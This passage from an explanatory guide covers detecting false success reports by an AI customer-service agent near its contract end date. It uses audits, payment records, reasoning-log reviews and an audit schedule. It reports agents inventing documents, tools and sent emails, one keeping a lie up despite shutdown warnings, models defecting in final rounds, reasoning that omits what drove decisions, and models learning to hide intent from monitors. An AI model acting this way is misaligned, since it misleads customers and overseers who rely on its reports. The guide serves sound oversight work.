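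Using several kinds of check together makes a false report more likely to be detected. If a staff audit detects one 40 per cent of the time, a customer survey 30 per cent and payment records 20 per cent, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 66 per cent. This assumes that the checks fail independently, which may not be true, because the survey and the audit may both miss a customer who gives up silently.

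Su also presents the remaining 34 per cent as an upper limit on the share of reported successes that are false, but the share can be higher. If the agent fails at 100 tasks and reports every one as a success, the checks catch 66 of those reports, and the 34 that remain are all false.

Monitoring should rely on evidence other than the agent's own reports. In Su's simulator, reported success exceeded real success by 33 percentage points without verification and by 15 points with basic verification. Su programmed the agents to exaggerate, so the size of the gap is not a forecast, but real agents have also reported things they did not do. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund in a simulation and never sent it. The card processor's payment records would have shown that no refund was sent, but a record of approved refunds would not. Bank disputes, repeat complaints and suppliers' invoices provide similar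 checks on the agent's other work.

### What reasoning logs can reveal

Many agents write down some of their reasoning before they act. Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models often wrote about "trust" and "reputation" through round nine of the repeated games, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten, when Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating entirely. The prompts labelled the choices with neutral letters, so the models' use of "defect" suggests that they recognised the kind of game they were playing.

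The change in wording would have given little warning, because it came in the same round as the change in behaviour. Its size is also uncertain, because the published word counts cover whole games rather than single rounds.

An alarm based on keywords would work badly, because a model can discuss defection in order to reject it, or defect without using the word. In those counts, Gemini 3 Pro used "defect" 5.1 times per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 used it 3.4 times, while GPT-5 Nano, which defected almost every time, used it only 0.8 times. Affonso describes the GPT-5 models as frequent users of "exploit" and "defect", which does not fit these figures for Nano.

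The analysis also used only the text that the models showed with their answers, and such text can omit what influenced a decision. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models test questions with hints to the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. An agent could likewise react to the end date without writing about it.

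Punishing an agent for what it writes can make its log less useful. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model trained not to admit misconduct in its reasoning could learn to hide its intention and continue the misconduct. So the vendor should not use the January log reviews to train the agent by rewarding explanations that look harmless.

Logs are more useful for finding cases to investigate than for clearing an agent of suspicion. A sentence such as "the contract ends Friday, so this customer cannot complain to us" is strong evidence that the end date influenced the agent, but finding no such sentence does little to rule out that influence.

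### Log reviews at real vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes log reviews at the company's seven office vending machines, which had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. Staff read the agents' Slack messages, but the logs of the agents' reasoning, software actions and messages to one another were too long to read in full.

Andon Labs therefore used other language models as reviewers. Some read short sections of the record as the agents worked and reported obvious misconduct. These sections overlapped so that an important exchange would not be split between two sections. Because these reviewers saw little context, they often could not tell whether a statement was true. A reasoning model also occasionally read much longer sections afterwards.

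The agents were asked each day to reflect on their goals, and could keep private notes that they were told nobody else would see. Andon Labs read these notes. Reading supposedly private notes may reveal more than an open log, but it depends on the agent believing a false statement, and it may stop working if later models learn about the practice.

Reasoning logs helped to explain some of the false statements. When someone asked an agent based on gpt-oss-20b for a safety inspection report that did not exist, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had no file and could not send email. In a reply that could have passed for a mistake if read without the log, it then invented a link and findings and claimed to have emailed the document.

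In another case, an agent based on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. When an employee who knew that no such tool existed questioned the agent, it invented a name and technical details for the tool. It never admitted the falsehood, even after a warning that it might be shut down. A reviewer without a list of the agent's real tools could have believed the claim. The retailer's reviewers would likewise need the refund policy, payment records and supplier contracts as well as the log.

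Andon Labs found that nearly all the deception served to please customers. It saw no refusals to shut down and no attempts to collect sensitive information. The report describes only selected incidents and does not give figures for how often the automated reviewers missed incidents or raised false alarms. It also does not order the incidents by time remaining, so it provides no evidence about whether behaviour changes near an end date.

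Some agents' language became more extreme over time, especially when they wrote to one another. For example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 described a delay in handling refunds as a "nuclear" crisis. Similar language in the last weeks of a contract might be caused by this drift rather than the end date.

Employees also tried to trick the agents several times on most days, which tested them thoroughly but made the setting less like an ordinary shop. Andon Labs said it might move to quieter sites if models began to notice the difference.

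### A schedule for the retailer

Suppose the retailer handles about ten refund claims a day. If approvals fell from 70 to 50 per cent on 11 January, a CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would raise an alarm around 15 January on average.

After an alarm, the retailer should first check whether the model was updated or the types of claim changed. It could then give copies of the agent the same recent claims but tell them the contract ends in the summer. If approvals recover, the stated date is probably affecting the agent. If they do not, the vendor may have cut the computing budget or changed the model, and the retailer should next examine the vendor's records for that week.

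| Date | Check |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Run the end-date test on 356 past claims in each version. Secure access to logs, payment records and model version numbers in the contract |
| February to November | Audit complaints at random, rising from three a month to eight. Record the type of claim and the model version with every decision |
| Each model update | Before the switch, run the fixed and fresh cases and repeat the end-date test. Afterwards, restart the CUSUM with a new normal rate |
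| 23 November to 7 December | Test the replacement for Claude Opus 4.5 and switch to it, six weeks before the old model retires |
| 8 to 31 December | Use about 240 claims to estimate the new approval rate for each type of claim. Audit ten of December's complaints |
| 1 January 2027 | Start the January CUSUM, adjusted for the type of claim |
| 11 January | When staff begin to approve refusals, chart the agent's proposed decision, because staff corrections would hide a change |
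| 31 January | Save the logs, messages and open cases before the vendor closes the account |
| 28 February | Compare promised refunds with the card processor's payments. Draw a random audit sample of 14 January complaints |
| 1 April | Compare repeat complaints within 60 days for January's cases and October's |
| 30 April | Use the audits and outcome records to decide whether to release the holdback |
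| 31 May | Count the last bank disputes, which come too late for the holdback but belong in any public review of the vendor |
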